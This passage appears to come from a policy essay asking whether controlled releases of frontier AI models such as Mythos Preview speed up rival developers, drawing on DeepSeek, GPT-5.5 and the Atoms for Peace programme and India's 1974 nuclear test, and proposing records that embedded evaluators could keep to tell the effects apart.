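DeepSeek's release caused alarm and some changes of plan, but there is little public evidence that it sped up American training schedules. DeepSeek also published its training method, which a controlled release would not include.

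### Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Sixteen days later, OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which also brought a large jump in hacking ability. OpenAI can't have trained GPT-5.5 in response, because training and testing a frontier model takes months. At most, the announcement affected the release date, the safeguards or how OpenAI described the model.

Of the three cases, this one best supports the view that rivals were already close, but it is weaker evidence about later models. Anthropic's announcement could still have led OpenAI, or a less careful developer, to put more computing power into hacking skills in May. But Anthropic's success may have had little effect on its rivals' progress if all the developers were getting similar results from larger models and better training methods.

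### Atoms for Peace

In the 1950s, the United States tried sharing a dangerous technology under certain conditions. In a speech to the United Nations on 8 December 1953, President Dwight Eisenhower warned that the knowledge needed to build nuclear weapons would eventually spread to other countries. He proposed that countries with nuclear material give some of it to an international agency, which would make it available for medicine, farming and electricity. He hoped this would also reduce military stockpiles and build trust with the Soviet Union.

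The programme became known as Atoms for Peace. In 1954, Congress changed the law to let the United States share civilian nuclear technology with other countries. The government then helped them build research reactors and trained their scientists, in return for promises not to use the help for weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency opened in 1957, but it did not adopt an inspection system until 1961, and that system covered only small reactors. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, countries without nuclear weapons agreed to inspections of all their nuclear material, but India refused to sign.

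In 1956, Canada agreed to supply India with a research reactor, and the United States provided the heavy water to run it. India promised to use both for peaceful purposes, but the agreements didn't provide for international inspections. India then extracted plutonium from the reactor's used fuel and used it in a nuclear device, which it exploded on 18 May 1974. The Indian government called the test a peaceful nuclear explosion and said it had kept its promise. Canada ended nuclear cooperation, and the main supplier countries agreed on stricter export rules, but neither step could recover the plutonium or undo what Indian scientists had learned.

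India might have built a bomb anyway, because it had a nuclear programme before Atoms for Peace and could have sought help from other countries. But the reactor gave it a quicker source of plutonium. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann found in 2009 that countries that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programmes, especially if they faced military threats. However, the bargain also helped create an inspection system that most countries eventually accepted, and only nine countries have nuclear weapons today.

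Sharing civilian nuclear technology did not slow the main arms race. The United States' stockpile grew from just over 1,000 nuclear warheads in 1953 to more than 18,000 in 1960, for reasons that had little to do with civilian reactors.

A supplied reactor resembles open weights more than a hosted model, because the supplier can't switch it off. But even the developer of a hosted model can't recall software and methods that users have already obtained, just as India's suppliers couldn't recall its plutonium. The history of Atoms for Peace is therefore a reason to settle the rules and inspections before giving anyone access, and to define forbidden uses precisely enough that a bomb can't count as a peaceful use.

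### Evidence that would separate the effects

Public release dates can't show what a company would have done if its rival hadn't released a model. Qi treats the release of four major models in November 2025 as evidence that companies rush to release together. The models could also have appeared together because the companies had bought similar chips at similar times.

Companies' internal schedules would be much more informative. If a release speeds up a rival, the rival is likely to bring forward its training or launch dates soon, shorten its safety tests or increase its computing budget. If the rival was already going to catch up, its plans are likely to stay about the same. Embedded evaluators could record these schedules before each major release and compare them with what happened, without publishing commercial secrets. They would also need to know how often companies change their plans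 when no competitor has released anything.

To test for a calming effect, researchers could look for launches that a company delayed, or safeguards that a government required, because of evidence from an earlier release. They could also compare controlled releases with announcements that gave nobody access, which would help show whether access has an effect beyond that of publicity. All these comparisons need records that begin well before the release, because a company that expects a competitor's launch may start hurrying months in advance.
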